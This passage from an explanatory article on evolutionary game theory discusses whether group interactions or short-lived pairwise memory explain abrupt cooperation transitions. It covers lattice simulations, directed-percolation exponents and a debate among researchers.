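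Villegas and Meloni confirmed both laws by solving the random process exactly for well-mixed populations of up to 500,000 players. Making the population 100 times larger reduces the remaining cooperation by a factor of 10 in the first case but only 4.6 in the second. The time until cooperators disappear grows with population size N as N^(1/2) in the first case and N^(2/3) in the second.

### On a lattice

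Civilini and colleagues also tried regular lattices. Cooperation could still survive when δ was above δ_c, but they observed no bistability, probably because the starting share matters less on a lattice than what happens at the borders between cooperating and defecting regions. Villegas and Meloni note that a sudden transition in a spatial population occurs where these borders stop moving, not where the stable mixture first appears in the equation. If a border moves towards the defectors, a cooperating region that is large enough can grow even when x is far below the critical mass.

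Their own lattice simulations test the gradual transition at S = 0 instead. Players occupy a triangular lattice, where each has six neighbours and belongs to six triangles. In one version, they play only pair games along the links. In the other, they play only three-player games on the triangles, with G = 0.25 and W = 0.5. Since G is now below W, the equation predicts no jump, and cooperation should appear gradually in both versions when S rises above zero.

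| Games | Threshold S, equation | Threshold S, lattice | Equation's share of cooperators at the lattice threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 0 | 0.0375 | 27% |
| Groups of three | 0 | 0.262 | 32% |

The last column follows from the payoff gap. Where the equation predicts that about 30% of players cooperate, cooperators on the lattice barely survive. With S above zero and T above 1, the pair game is a snowdrift game, so this agrees with Hauert and Doebeli's finding that lattices often inhibit cooperation in such games.

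Ohtsuki and Nowak's correction for pairwise comparison and six neighbours moves the threshold for pairs to S = 0.02, which accounts for about half of the observed shift. Stronger selection and the lattice's triangles may account for the rest. The much larger shift for groups of three probably depends on the payoffs as well as the group size, because small clusters of cooperators earn less in the three-player game. Two neighbouring cooperators each earn 1 from their pair game, but only 0.25 from each of the two triangles they share if everyone around them defects.

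The lattice also changes how cooperation dies out at the threshold. Directed percolation is a standard model of activity that spreads between neighbours and cannot restart once it has died out everywhere, like an infection with no outside source. Many processes of this kind follow the same power laws near their thresholds, with exponents that depend on the number of dimensions but not on the details of the process.

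Villegas and Meloni started runs from a single cooperator on lattices of up to 4,096 × 4,096 players and recorded how long cooperation survived. In the mean-field approximation, the probability that cooperation survives to time t falls as 1/t. On the lattice, it fell as t^(−0.44) for pairs and t^(−0.45) for groups of three, close to the exponent of −0.4505 for two-dimensional directed percolation. Between t = 1,000 and t = 100,000, that is a fall of about eightfold instead of a hundredfold. Pairs and groups of three have very different thresholds but the same exponents. The replicator equation gives the wrong values for both the thresholds and the exponents.

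### Does the jump need group interactions?

Civilini and colleagues concluded that group interactions provide "a novel explanation for the survival of cooperation". This is correct within their model, because cooperation dies out if all games are played in pairs with the same T and S. Villegas and Meloni object that pairwise encounters can produce the same jump if they leave a short-lived memory.

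Their alternative model has up to three kinds of memory, but with T = 1.1, S = −0.1 and a = 1 it needs only two. When two cooperators meet, they create a trace X. A defector who encounters X may start to cooperate. Encounters between defectors and X also create a second trace, Y, and a cooperator who encounters Y may defect. Both traces fade quickly, which keeps the amount of X near x² and the amount of Y near x²(1 − x). If both traces convert players at the rate 0.6δ, their combined effect on cooperation is

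0.6δ[x²(1 − x) − x³(1 − x)] = 0.6δx²(1 − x)²

Players also imitate each other directly, with a slight bias towards defection that contributes −0.05x(1 − x). The total is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[0.6δx(1 − x) − 0.05]

The term in brackets is half the payoff gap of the original game, so the rest points are the same. Each event involves at most two participants, counting a trace as a participant.

In simulations of a well-mixed population, this model had the same stable share, critical mass and chance effects near the critical mass as the game on random hypergraphs. The rest points had to match, because Villegas and Meloni choose the rates to reproduce the game's equation. The match still shows that observing a jump or a critical mass is not enough to infer that people interact in groups.

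Researchers on both sides accept this point. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, calls the jump found by Civilini and colleagues (2024) "non-diagnostic" because many systems with nonlinear reinforcement show similar jumps. Arenas, Battiston and Gabrielli (2026), in *When higher-order interactions matter*, defend models with groups but agree that an abrupt transition alone is not evidence for them. Battiston also co-wrote the 2024 study.

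They disagree more about what a pairwise substitute achieves. Arenas and colleagues argue that removing groups from a model may only move the complexity elsewhere, and that two models can be equivalent for one question but not for another. The memory model illustrates both points. It replaces one variable with several, and it has the same rest points however fast the traces fade, but it follows the same path over time only if they fade quickly. If Y fades very slowly, the cooperative state can become unstable. Any player can encounter a trace that two others left behind, so the traces are not quite personal memories.

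Rommens, Traversa and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models* that no exact rewriting of a process can reduce the number of variables that must act jointly in it. This is consistent with Villegas and Meloni's memory model, because that model is a different process with the same large-scale behaviour. In a companion essay, *Is higher-order physics different?*, Villegas and Meloni (2026) concede that replacing groups with a vastly larger set of hidden variables would not explain a system equally well. Whether the two or three traces in their memory model are too many is a matter of judgement.

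The evidence for equivalence also covers only well-mixed populations and random hypergraphs. The lattice simulations compared three-player games with ordinary two-player games, not with the memory model, and used payoffs for which no jump is expected. So nobody has shown that memory and groups have the same effect on a jump in a spatial population.

Villegas and Meloni suggest interventions to distinguish the two explanations, simultaneous exposure and accumulated memory. For example, an experiment could leave enough time between encounters for any memory of the last one to fade. Cooperation should then collapse if it depends on memory, but survive if it depends on three people playing together.
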